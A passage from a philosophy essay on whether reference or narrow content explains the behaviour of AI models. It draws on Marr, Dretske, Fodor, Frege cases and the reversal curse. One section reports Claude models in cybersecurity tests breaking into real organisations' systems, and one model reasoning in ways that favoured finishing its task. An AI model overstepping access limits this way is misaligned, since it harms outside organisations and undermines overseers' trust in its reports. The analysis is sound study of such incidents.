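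Gabriel Segal replied in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989) that Marr's theory gives no reason to credit either person with a state about shadows or cracks in particular, since their visual systems cannot tell the two apart. He would say both states represent a "crackdow", meaning either a crack or a shadow. On this reading the duplicates see the same thing, and a mistake about shadows must come from some later judgement. But it is hard to know when to stop widening the content in this way. If a theorist widens it every time something new causes the state, the state can never be wrong, and representing something is just tracking it.

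Egan concedes more to Burge. She agrees that Marr usually gave states broad contents, but she denies premise 4, because she thinks he did not use those contents to decide which states were of the same kind. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (Egan 1999) supports this with examples of how Marr assigned contents. What he called an edge can go with a change in a surface's orientation, depth, lighting or reflectance, so he described edges as representing any of these. A single zero-crossing often matches nothing in particular in the scene. Marr described it as representing a sudden change in the image, although it presumably had some outside cause. Egan concludes that he picked whichever content helped to explain what the system was doing, and that the mathematics already determined which state it was.

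She extends the point with an example that Martin Davies had used to argue for the opposite view. Suppose one creature's visual system has a component, the "visex", that works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. Another creature's auditory system has a physically identical component, the "audex", that works out a property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two, both creatures would function exactly as before, so Egan counts the components as the same mechanism. She thinks different senses may really share a mechanism in this way, because the filter at the start of Marr's theory only smooths a curve, and every sense probably has a filter that does the same.

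Egan classifies mechanisms this way mainly because it makes a theory more general, since a theory that ignores where a mechanism sits can cover every place it might sit. But this reason also counts against the causal-role claim. The visex and the audex compute the same function, but their causal roles differ because the visex receives its input from the eyes and the audex from the ears. Many units in a neural network likewise apply the same formula to their inputs, although one helps to recognise cats and another helps to close brackets. Someone who wants to know why the network printed "cat" needs to distinguish these units, even if that makes the explanation less general. Egan says only that narrower classifications are better when other things are equal, which they aren't in this case.

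The dispute over Marr continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2010 book in which Burge defends his view of perceptual psychology, and *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* grants that Burge captured something important about Marr but calls his account "misleadingly incomplete". Marr's own advice gives Burge some support. He told researchers to study the problem a system solves before studying the mechanism, and the problem of vision is hard to state without mentioning surfaces and light. Egan treats this as advice for discovering the right description of the mechanism. Both readings fit what Marr did, so his example probably can't settle how psychologists should classify states. It does show that an explanation of why vision works must mention the surroundings, which neither Burge nor Egan doubts.

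### Deeds described by what they affect

Christopher Peacocke made a more general argument for externalism in 1994, one that doesn't depend on Marr. Psychologists often describe what they want to explain by its relation to the surroundings, as when they ask how people see depth. Peacocke argued that a purely formal account of computation could not answer such questions, because it would explain each formal state by another formal state but not explain why the person is in a state that is about depth.

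Egan answers by dividing the explanation into two parts. One describes the mathematical function the mechanism computes, and the other describes what its states correlate with in its normal surroundings. In a world where light travelled along bent paths, the mechanism that works out depth would do the same calculation and get the same numbers, but the numbers would not be depths. Egan's explanation of how people see depth combines the calculation with the way light actually travels. Neither part requires treating the mechanism in the other world as a different kind of mechanism.

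Peacocke objected that this explains how an organism deals with its surroundings, but not why it is in states that are about those surroundings, which was his question. Egan replied that scientists don't have to preserve the everyday way of classifying what they explain, any more than chemists have to preserve everyday ideas about substances. Whether or not this satisfies Peacocke, her two-part explanation works well for actions, since a copy's command and its connection together explain which database it deleted.

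Externalists could instead argue from a difference in deeds to a difference in mental states. Egan points out that they would then need a reason to call the deeds different that doesn't depend on the intentions behind them. Otherwise the argument would be circular, because it would assume the difference in mental states that it is meant to establish.

The two servers meet this requirement, but the cable already explains why their actions differ. The models that advise people to boil ditch water help externalists less. Their users boil different liquids, but the advice itself differs only if we already accept that one model's states are about H₂O and the other's are about XYZ.

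Egan also thinks it is better to treat a system and its surroundings separately, even when both matter. For example, a physicist explains a leaf's path in a storm by combining several factors that can vary independently, and so can also say how the leaf would have fallen in a lighter wind.

### Models that attacked real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes something similar to the two-servers case, which came to light in July 2026. In the tests, Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006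 test runs.

A fully sealed test could have copied everything the models encountered. If it had returned the same replies at every step, a model with the same weights and random choices would have issued the same commands, but it would have completed an exercise instead of breaking into somebody's systems. The misconfiguration explains why the actions were real intrusions, just as the cable explains why the orders disappeared.

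Explaining the commands themselves is harder. In July, Anthropic said that the models generally attacked real systems because they mistakenly believed those systems were part of the exercise. It revised this account in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and concedes that the company's claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what they had said. The three models that Anthropic studied in depth also differed in what they took their surroundings to be.

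Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack the company because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

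Anthropic tested how these statements related to the models' actions by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

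These experiments changed the models' inputs and did not directly set any internal variable, so they are indirect evidence about internal states. Still, they make a simple false-belief explanation less plausible for Mythos 5. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed everything was simulated, evidence against the simulation would probably have made more difference. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing its task. It also reports weak signs, from the model's activations, that some of the statements did not match the model's internal state.

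Opus 4.7 raises a different problem for an externalist. If its states referred to anything, they referred to the right company, which it correctly represented as real. But it was wrong about whether it had permission. A list of the things its states referred to would therefore leave out this error, which was the most important part of the explanation. Researchers could detect the error's effect by changing the evidence about permission.

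In July, Anthropic wrote that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on how the model understands its situation. The model's choice of commands does depend on that understanding, but the harm also depends on the situation itself. In a perfect replica of the real environment, a reckless model could issue the same commands without hurting anyone.

### Triggering and structuring causes

So far the questions have been about what a system did on one occasion. Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), pointed out that one can also ask how the system came to be set up to do it. When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. Dretske calls the electrician's earlier wiring of the strip to the furnace a structuring cause. The electrician chose the strip because its bending depends on the temperature,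 so that correlation helps explain why bending now switches on the furnace.

Dretske thought that learning can do what the electrician does. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs when food is near, and the animal gets the food if it reaches out at those times. Learning may then connect the state to the movement because the state indicated food. Dretske held that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating food, and that this function makes it represent food. He also thought that the behaviour psychologists want to explain is the whole process in which the state causes the movement. What the state indicated in the past can explain that process, even though only the state's present physical properties move the arm.

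Training a network works in a similar way, and in a simple case one can see it in the arithmetic. Imagine an image classifier with a single output, the probability that a picture shows a cat. A common training method changes the weight w from one unit to that output by

Δw = η Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the unit's activation for picture i, pᵢ is the network's current probability for that picture, yᵢ is 1 if the picture's label is "cat" and 0 otherwise, and η is a small fixed number. Suppose the network gives every picture a probability of 0.5, and that the unit has an activation of 1 for ten pictures and 0 for the rest. If nine of the ten pictures have the label "cat", the weight rises by η(9 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 4η. If only five do, it doesn't change at all. So the unit comes to push the network towards "cat" because it tracked cats in the training pictures, or at least because it tracked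 their labels.

This is a real explanation, and it mentions something outside the network. To see what it applies to, suppose a random number generator produced a second network with exactly the same weights as the trained one. For a network with a billion weights of sixteen bits each, the chance of this is one in 2 to the power of sixteen billion. The two networks give the same output for every picture, and any intervention has the same effect in both. The trained network's unit pushes towards "cat" because of what it tracked during training, but this explanation doesn't apply to the matching unit in the second network, which on Dretske's theory doesn't represent cats.

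So the history explains how the unit got its causal role, but the role alone is enough to explain any particular output. An engineer can find out why the network mislabelled a fox by examining the unit, without asking where the weights came from. To explain why the network contains a unit so well suited to finding cats, she has to look at the training. Without training, as in the case of the random network, the network's success would be an extremely unlikely coincidence.

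Dretske's distinction doesn't separate the copies on the two servers, because they share a training run. It doesn't clearly separate the models on the two planets either, although their "water" states trace back to different liquids. Those states got their role from the pattern of words, which came from people writing about a liquid that looked and tasted a certain way to them. The pattern, the look and the taste are the same on both planets.

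In practice, developers ask about structuring causes. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for whatever had led Mythos 5 to interpret evidence with such bias. It found no single root cause. The biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced it in a separate test. A complete record of the model's activations during the incidents would not have answered Anthropic's question, which was about how the model came to be disposed to reason that way.

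### Properties that do no local work

Fodor worried in 1987 that reference, which depends on things outside the system, could affect behaviour only through some crazy mechanism. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in *Functionalism and Broad Content* (1988), accept that broad content does not itself produce behaviour, but argue that it can still explain it. One of their examples is a closed flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules broke the glass, and the temperature gave them no extra push. But the temperature made it more or less certain that some molecules or other would strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that such a property "programs" for an effect, meaning that its presence ensures that there is some other property that produces the effect.

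A program explanation can contain information that a more detailed one leaves out. Someone who lists only the molecules that broke the flask hasn't told us that others would have broken it if those had missed. Similarly, the description "the agent believed it was on a test server" could be true of many different patterns of activation, each of which would have led to the delete command. This is a good reason not to insist on the most detailed description of a network.

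Jackson and Pettit's argument is a weaker reason to prefer reference. Suppose someone explains the delete command by saying that the copy had a state about the live database, which it represented as a test database. Representing the database as a test database helps ensure that some pattern of activations produces the command. The fact that the state is about the live database adds nothing, since the copy on the test server has a state about a different database and sends the same command. A description of the state's causal role can also leave out the details of the activations, so it can program for the command just as well. The argument shows that broad properties can explain without doing local causal work, but it leaves open whether the broad part of the description makes the explanation succeed.

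Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality offers a way to ask this. In *Mental Causation* (1992), he describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. Being scarlet is too specific to best explain the peck, because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Being coloured is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored blue. Being red is proportional to the effect, because it is enough for the peck whatever the exact shade, and nothing less specific would have been enough. Yablo applied the idea to broad mental states in *Wide Causation* (1997).

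The exact activations are usually too specific to explain the delete command, since small changes to them would not change the command. Reference to the live database is also too specific, because moving the cable would not change the command either. A state that represents the current database as a test database, and that leads the model to clear it, has about the right level of detail. Proportionality therefore supports using a fairly abstract description of causal role to explain tokens.

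The deed is different, since the command isn't enough for the loss of the orders. Let S be 1 if the copy sends the command and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if its cable runs to the live server and 0 otherwise. Without backups or other safeguards, the loss is

L = S × C.

An externalist can describe a single state that is present only when both S and C are 1, such as an instruction aimed at the live database. That state is proportional to the loss, so an explanation can legitimately cite it. But someone who learns that the state is absent doesn't know whether the model refrained or the cable ran elsewhere. Egan's separate factors are more useful to a company trying to prevent the next accident, which needs to know the difference because retraining the model changes S and rewiring the server changes C.

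The broad description explains more when the agent keeps adjusting its connection to the same thing. Suppose an agent backs up a company's orders database every night, and looks up the database's address first because engineers often move it. Over a month the agent sends its commands to five different servers. Each night's address is too specific to explain the pattern, but every night the agent was dealing with the orders database, wherever it was. Someone who knows this can predict which data will be backed up next week without knowing the address or anything about the agent's activations.

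An individualist could reply that the agent follows a rule to look up the entry called "orders" and back up whatever is there. A duplicate agent in another company follows the same rule and protects different data. This is correct, and the rule explains the agent's commands in both companies. But it doesn't explain why this company's orders are safe unless we add that the directory's entry for "orders" is reliably up to date. The broad description includes that condition, so it is a good summary for someone who cares about the orders, but it stops being reliable as soon as the directory is wrong.

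On the two planets, the proportional explanation of the models' weights mentions the surroundings, but only in respects that the planets share. People wrote as they did because a clear liquid fell as rain and filled the lakes. Mentioning that the liquid was H₂O would be too specific, as mentioning scarlet was for the pigeon, because XYZ would have led to the same texts. Externalists can use proportionality to defend explanations that mention things outside the system, but it does not support Putnam's distinction between the two liquids.

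### Where this leaves tokens, deeds and success

None of these arguments shows that reference explains why a model produced particular tokens on a particular occasion. Dretske's comes closest, because tracking during training can explain why a state tends to produce those tokens at all. Program explanation and proportionality do apply to single outputs, but there they support only an abstract description of causal role.

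The argument from deeds correctly concludes that an explanation of a deed must mention the system's surroundings. It doesn't establish that the internal states belong to different kinds, since one can mention the surroundings separately. Program explanation and proportionality make it legitimate to combine the states and surroundings in a single broad description of the deed, and doing so is useful in the case of the backup agent.

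Burge's argument from Marr is strongest when success is what needs explaining, because a visual system that relies on things being rigid gets depth right only where most things are rigid. Dretske's argument also applies to success, since training explains why a system's states suit the conditions in which it learned. When those conditions change, the system's training and its current surroundings may no longer explain the same things. A classifier trained on photographs of cats has the same history after someone points its camera at foxes, but that history no longer makes its answers right.

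## Whether reference is enough: same reference, different role

An externalist can hold that reference sometimes helps to explain an action. A stronger view is that psychologists can classify beliefs and desires by what they refer to, and need no other kind of content. Fodor adopted this stronger view in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), three years after his last argument for narrow content. *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?* (Aydede and Robbins 2001) points out that his official aim was to show only that the laws of psychology may be about reference, for all anyone knows, not that they must be. He later made a bolder claim in *Minds without Meanings*, written with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes them as calling purely referential semantics "the only available candidate for a naturalistic science of cognition".

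### How Fodor gave up narrow content

Fodor still thought that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, but he now held that a state's content consists entirely of its causal or lawful connections with things in the world. Brook and Stainton (1996), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe the problem this created. Psychological laws would be about reference, but the mechanisms that carry them out would respond to form, and no form inside the head can guarantee a connection with something outside it. Fodor compared expecting such a guarantee to expecting that having ears would guarantee having siblings.

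Fodor answered that psychology only needs form and reference to go together reliably in the actual world, even if nothing guarantees that they will. Nearly everything that looks like a dollar bill is one, because the police catch counterfeiters, even though looking like a dollar bill doesn't make something one. Form and reference fail to match in twin cases, where one form has two references, and in Frege cases, where two forms have one reference. Fodor argued that twin cases don't happen in our world or in any world with similar laws, and that Frege cases happen only by accident.

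Twin Earth is certainly fiction. Among AI models, however, exact duplicates are ordinary, because companies run many copies of the same weights. Even so, the two-servers case does less damage to a psychology of reference than one might expect. Consider this law:

If an agent wants to clear database D and believes a certain command will clear D, then, other things being equal, it sends the command.

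Both copies obey the law, one with the test database as D and the other with the live database. Classifying their states by reference draws an unnecessary distinction here, but it doesn't make the law false. Frege cases are more serious because they seem to make laws of this kind false.

### One city, two beliefs

The ancient Greeks called the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus, and both are the planet Venus. Someone who wants to see Hesperus goes outside after sunset, and someone who wants to see Phosphorus gets up before dawn. Both desires refer to Venus, so classifying them by reference groups them together and can't explain why the two people act at different times.

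Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts both states in one person. Pierre grows up in France believing something he expresses as "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to London, learns English by immersion and comes to believe something he expresses as "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres is the city he lives in, so he might save up for a holiday in Londres while complaining about London. If we classify his beliefs by reference, he believes of one city both that it is pretty and that it isn't. But he has not reasoned badly, and reflection alone would not reveal the contradiction to him.

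Almotahari and Gray (2020), in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, give an example that holds nearly everything else fixed. Fred wants his elderly neighbour, Samuel Clemens, to think well of him. When a friend convinces him that Clemens is vain, Fred writes Clemens a flattering letter. In a second version, the friend convinces him that Mark Twain is vain. Fred doesn't know that Clemens is Twain, and he doesn't write a letter. He isn't drunk, tired or busy in either version, and his desire and belief are about the same man in both.

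The objection to the strong externalist claim can therefore be put in four steps.

1. If reference is enough for psychological explanation, then beliefs and desires that match in reference should lead to the same behaviour, other things being equal.
2. Fred's beliefs and desires match in reference across the two versions of the story.
3. Fred writes a letter in only one version, and no illness, distraction or other disturbance accounts for the difference.
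4. So reference is not enough for psychological explanation.

This argument doesn't by itself justify a return to narrow content. Robert Stalnaker, an externalist, agrees that we have to distinguish Pierre's own picture of the world from the proposition that London is pretty, but he denies that the picture must be independent of Pierre's surroundings. Frege cases are evidence against classifying states by reference alone, but they don't show what else a classification needs.

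### Whether Frege cases are accidents

Fodor disputes step 3. Psychological laws hold only when other things are equal, and he thinks that in a Frege case they aren't. His example is Oedipus, who wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it, but married her anyway because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. Fodor says Oedipus is an exception to the law that people try to get what they want, not a counterexample to it. If he isn't to dismiss every counterexample as an exception, he needs a reason that doesn't simply assume that the laws are about reference. Aydede and Robbins set out his reason, which is roughly as follows.

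1. People can't choose A over B unless they believe that they would still prefer A if they knew all the facts.
2. An action succeeds only by accident unless the beliefs behind it are true.
3. No psychology can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.
4. So people normally act as they would if they knew all the relevant facts.
5. So any psychology, whatever it says about content, may treat those who act in ignorance of an identity as exceptions.

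The sensible thought behind this is that if people often failed to realise that two of their ideas were of the same thing, they would keep getting things they didn't want, however carefully they planned. It would then be a mystery why planning helps.

Premise 1 is false, though, at least if it is about rational choice. Aydede and Robbins imagine someone who has a dangerous allergy to mint and would also prefer to avoid cholesterol. The orange sweets on a counter contain cholesterol but no mint. Each green sweet has a 10 per cent chance of containing mint and a 10 per cent chance of containing cholesterol. The sensible choice is orange. But if the two risks are independent, the chance that a green sweet contains neither is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so she should expect that she would have chosen green if she had known all the facts. In a footnote, Fodor had weakened the premise to require only that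 a preference be as strong as the belief that it would survive full information. This version fails too, because her preference for orange is strong and her confidence that it would survive is low.

Step 4 doesn't follow either. Premise 3 implies that most rational actions succeed, but Oedipus can fail twice in a life of mostly successful actions. If psychologists set aside every action the agent would have changed with full information, they would leave almost all unsuccessful actions unexplained, and people want those explained too. Aydede and Robbins explain more simply why prudence works. Careful people have well-justified beliefs, which tend to be true. This explanation works equally well if psychological laws distinguish Jocasta from Mother, and such laws would also cover Oedipus's wedding.

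Brook and Stainton ask what keeps form and reference together. In Fodor's comparison with dollar bills, the police play this role, but he names nothing that plays it for form and reference. They suggest that saying mismatches are rare doesn't identify a mechanism, any more than saying there are no elephants in Lake Ontario does. The best candidate they can think of is natural selection, although Fodor showed little enthusiasm for evolutionary arguments elsewhere in the book.

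Training gives a language model some reason to connect "Twain" and "Clemens", because it includes texts that use both names for one man. But training can't connect names that people invent afterwards. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to clear the database db-7 and never to touch the payroll database, and nobody mentions that db-7 is the payroll database. The agent clears it. If we classify its instructions by reference, it had orders to clear a database and to leave that same database alone, and we can't say why it followed the first order and not the second. Fodor relied on such cases being rare for people, which seems a poor assumption for agents like this one, because engineers routinely give one machine a name, an address and several aliases. Fodor also held that rational agents make a point of learning the facts on which their success depends, and a cautious agent would look up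 what db-7 contained. When an agent doesn't, its developers will want to know how it used the two names.

Almotahari and Gray defend Fodor's conclusion better, because their defence doesn't depend on how rare Frege cases are. They call two representations of one object coordinated if the way they represent it directly encodes that it is the same object. When a logician writes "Fa" and "Ga", the repeated "a" does this without a further statement that a is a. Fred's thoughts about Clemens and Twain are uncoordinated. Almotahari and Gray treat coordination as part of how the brain implements beliefs, below the level that psychological laws describe. An albino raven doesn't refute the law that ravens are black, because its genes implement being a raven in an unusual way. They think Fred is the same kind of exception to the law about flattery. They count it as abnormal to have a belief and a desire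 that would together justify an action but are uncoordinated, not merely to have two unconnected ideas of one man.

Almotahari and Gray also draw on Yablo's idea of proportionality to argue that, if Frege cases are the only consideration, the laws should mention reference alone. That may be right about laws, but explaining why Fred wrote no letter still requires mentioning the missing coordination, just as explaining why a raven is white requires mentioning its genes. Almotahari and Gray accept that one can specify the exceptions only in lower-level vocabulary. Reference could therefore be enough for stating the laws of psychology but not for explaining what a particular person or model does.

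### Two names inside the head

At the lower level, Fodor thought that Oedipus had two mental words for one woman, which differed in form but not in content, and that this difference explained why he was happy to marry Jocasta. So in 1994 he claimed that reference is the only content that psychological laws need, while accepting that a state's other properties can also affect behaviour.

Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argues that this answer depends on causal role after all. "London" and "Londres" are different words, so it is easy to credit Pierre with two mental names. In another of Kripke's puzzles, there is only one public name. A man hears about Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and doesn't realise they are the same person. Fodor can say that the man has two mental names, Paderewski₁ and Paderewski₂, but our reason for believing this is that he draws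 different conclusions about the pianist and the statesman. If a similar confusion arose over Paderewski₁ alone, we would have to split that name too. Bilgrami concludes that functional role is primary and syntax follows from it.

Fodor could reply that inferences are only our evidence for a difference in form, and that the difference exists in the brain with or without it. Bilgrami anticipates this kind of reply and thinks it would commit Fodor to a neat match between types of thought and types of brain state, a view Fodor had always rejected.

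Researchers can record a language model's activations for "Paderewski" in a sentence about a concert and in a sentence about a treaty. The activations will differ, but they will also differ between two sentences about concerts. If every numerical difference made a new name, the model would have almost as many names for Paderewski as there are sentences about him. To decide which differences matter, a researcher has to find out which ones change what later layers do. This supports Bilgrami, but only for systems whose activations vary with context. In a conventional program that stores each name as a fixed string of characters, a researcher can count the names without observing what the program does with them.

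Fodor also needed something like causal role to settle what some words refer to. Whenever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so correlation alone can't determine whether "rabbit" refers to the rabbit or to its parts. According to Brook and Stainton, he proposed checking which inferences a speaker accepts. An attached ear is part of both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit, but nothing is both a whole rabbit and the front half of one. So a speaker whose words refer to parts will sometimes accept a sentence that applies both "rabbit" and "front half of a rabbit" to the same thing, while a speaker whose words refer to wholes will always reject it.

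In a 2008 book, Fodor again used the language of thought to answer Frege's problem and the Paderewski puzzle. *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) says most of that discussion is mistaken. Even if Fodor's answer succeeds, it explains the behaviour by distinguishing vehicles that have the same reference, so the strong claim holds only as a claim about content.

### Facts that a model can recall in one direction

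Language models sometimes fail in ways that look like Frege cases. Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described one in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to produce Hawthorne's name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it was right 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. The models could usually reverse a fact if it was in the prompt and not just in the training data.

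Those numbers are for models from 2023, and researchers have since found ways to reduce or avoid the problem. Olga Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), greatly reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order, with names left intact. Zhengkai Lin and colleagues, in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), found that models could often answer the reversed question if it was multiple choice, with the right name listed among the options. This worked for facts that the training text had stated with the name before the description.

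"Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" name two different people, so the celebrity questions are not a Frege case, even though the model has trouble naming one when given the other. The Hawthorne example is closer, since "Uriah Hawthorne" and "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" pick out the same man. But Fred had never learned that Twain was Clemens, while the model had been trained on a sentence connecting the name with the description. The model is more like a pupil who can translate a Latin word into English but can't think of the Latin when given the English. We wouldn't say that the pupil takes the two words to mean different things. The multiple-choice result fits this comparison, since recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

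In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), Boshi Wang and Huan Sun suggest instead that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, may represent the same thing inconsistently, depending on whether it reads about it as the subject of a sentence or has to predict it as the object. If they are right, the model has two uncoordinated representations of Hawthorne, and his case is much more like Fred's. Their evidence comes mainly from controlled training experiments, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 failed for this reason.

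Whichever diagnosis is correct, the reference of the model's state doesn't explain the pattern. "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "*Abyssal Melodies* is by Hawthorne" describe the same man, the same work and the same relation. Someone who knew only that the model had stored this fact would expect it to answer both questions. To predict the failure, they would also need to know which cues activate the state.

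### Facts that arrive too late

A second kind of failure occurs with questions that take two steps. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Sohee Yang and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), found stronger evidence for the first step in larger models, but not for the second. Representing Lennon is evidently a separate ability from using that representation to find his wife.

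Eden Biran and colleagues looked for the reason in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They found that models typically work out the middle entity in their early layers and take the second step in later ones. Information passes through the layers in order, so if the middle entity appears late, the layers that could have supplied the answer may already have run. To test this, they took an activation from a later layer and put it into an earlier layer during a fresh run on the same question. In up to 66 per cent of the cases a model had got wrong, at least one such replacement produced the right answer.

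If the activations refer to anything, the original activation and the transplanted one are both about Lennon, but only the second leads to Ono. That would make this a Frege case, but it has a different cause from the philosophers' examples. Fred thinks of one man in two ways and doesn't know that they are the same man. Here, the activation is the same list of numbers both times, and nobody needs to tell the model that two people are the same.

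The two activations match in both form and reference, but they have different effects because they occur at different layers. This is awkward for Fodor, who explained Oedipus's behaviour by a difference in form, because the activations differ in their causal role instead.

The researchers tried many combinations of layers, so 66 per cent is the share of failures that at least one transplant could repair, not the success rate of a typical transplant. A transplant also gives the model extra layers of processing, which might help for other reasons. Still, the transplants are interventions, so they are better evidence than a probe would be that the model uses its representation of Lennon. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes another such test, in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations and the model became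 worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

### Whether the words refer at all

All these tests assume that a model's states refer, and many people doubt even that its words do. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) defends reference on externalist grounds. Cappelen and Dever claim that facts outside an AI system determine its content, and that existing externalist theories need revision because philosophers built them around human beings. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for inherited reference is also externalist.

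Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy wrote what they call an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen, *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024). They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as the name "Peano", but warn against extending it to language in general. That restriction seems reasonable, because a chain of use leading back to one man is a plausible account of "Peano", but this kind of account works poorly for words like "although".

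Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, lists Baggio and Murphy among those who think that models grasp how expressions relate to one another but not how they relate to the world. He favours a mixed account in which chains of use fix the reference of names, and a model's internal organisation fixes the reference of words such as colour terms. He also objects to the view that only chatbots refer because only they have learned from human feedback. If a model were already so good that feedback changed none of its weights, the chatbot would be identical to the model before feedback, yet on this view only the chatbot would refer. Søgaard finds this absurd, but an externalist who accepts Twin Earth may not, since that is also a case in which internal duplicates differ in reference. However, the two models would give the same answers to the same prompts, so the disputed difference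 in reference couldn't explain any of those answers.

Cappelen and Dever's main example shows the limits of the debate. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, which is too low. She asks what makes that number a measure of her creditworthiness. The bank tells her that engineers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. With other training data, the same program might have judged people's politics instead. An externalist would use facts like these about the network's training to explain what "550" means.

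But Lucie also wants to know why she got 550 and not some other number, and she can't learn that from the training history. The cause might be her income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. Suppose a philosopher proved that one unit in the network refers to late payments. Lucie would have a good lead, but the unit might have made no difference to her score. To find out, someone would have to change its value and run her application again.

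## Contents fixed from the inside

The models on the two planets give the same advice about ditch water because they are in the same internal state. Externalists can't give the natural explanation, that both models represent the water as unsafe to drink, because they hold that only the model on Earth has states about water. So either the shared state has some content that is the same in both models, or the explanation doesn't need content.

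Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, argues that a person and their Twin Earth duplicate share a kind of content. He imagines that his trousers are on fire and he thinks he is lucky to be standing by a swimming pool full of water. His duplicate on Twin Earth stands by a pool of XYZ. Both jump in, apparently for the same reason. Block also imagines a tour bus with half its passengers from each planet and no relevant differences in their genes or sensory stimulation. If only the passengers from Earth believe that water is wet, a psychologist has to explain this difference by a factor that has had no effect on anyone's body. Block thinks this conflicts with how psychologists explain differences between people.

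The bus example is a reason to have a classification that groups all the passengers together, but it isn't a reason to give up the other one. A difference in nationality doesn't show up in anyone's body either, yet half the passengers might need a visa because of it. Block also recognizes that a classification shared by duplicates might not be a classification by content, and he has a theory to fill that gap.

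### Content as a role in reasoning

According to Block, duplicates share the conceptual role of their states, which is the part of a state's causal role that matters to reasoning and decisions. He compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes whatever about herring affects human dining but not the fact that they may amuse penguins. His later encyclopedia entry, *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998), adds that the role includes the effects a thought would have had if the stimuli or the person's other states had been different. Researchers can measure such effects in a network by intervening on it. Block's roles include nothing beyond the skin, whereas Gilbert Harman's version of the theory includes the things a person sees and handles, so it can give duplicates different contents.

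The theory is easiest to test on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a mental symbol for "and", written # here. Step 1 is the inference from P and Q to P # Q, step 2 is the inference from P # Q to P, and step 3 is the inference from P # Q to Q. If these steps never lead from true beliefs to a false one, then P # Q must be true whenever P and Q are both true (by step 1), false whenever P is false (by step 2), and false whenever Q is false (by step 3). These conditions cover every combination of truth values and give the truth table for "and". A symbol for "or" would fit step 1 but not steps 2 and 3.

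This relies heavily on the supposition, though. Actual thinkers sometimes miss an obvious conclusion or draw a wrong one, and these mistakes are as much a part of the causal role as their good inferences, so something else has to determine which steps are correct. The logician Arthur Prior also showed in 1960 that some roles fit no truth table. Anyone using his invented word "tonk" can infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q", and so can get from any belief to any other. A program could easily contain a symbol with this role, but it is hard to say what the symbol would mean.

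It is harder to say which inferences fix the meaning of a word for a thing than the meaning of a word like "and". Block asks whether two people mean different things by "tiger" if only one of them would infer "dangerous" from it, and whether they do if only one would infer "animal". He points out that if we count only the inferences that are true by definition, "cat" and "dog" have the same role, since each is just a word for some kind of animal. Counting the inference from "cat" to "can probably purr" would distinguish them, but then it is not obvious which other inferences to leave out.

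Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in *Holism* (1992). It runs roughly as follows.

1. If a state's content is its role in inference, either all of its inferences count towards the content or only some do.
2. If only some count, they must be the ones that are true by definition.
3. There is no principled distinction between inferences that are true by definition and inferences that rest on beliefs about the world.
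4. So all of them count.
5. No two people make all the same inferences, and nor does one person from one week to the next.
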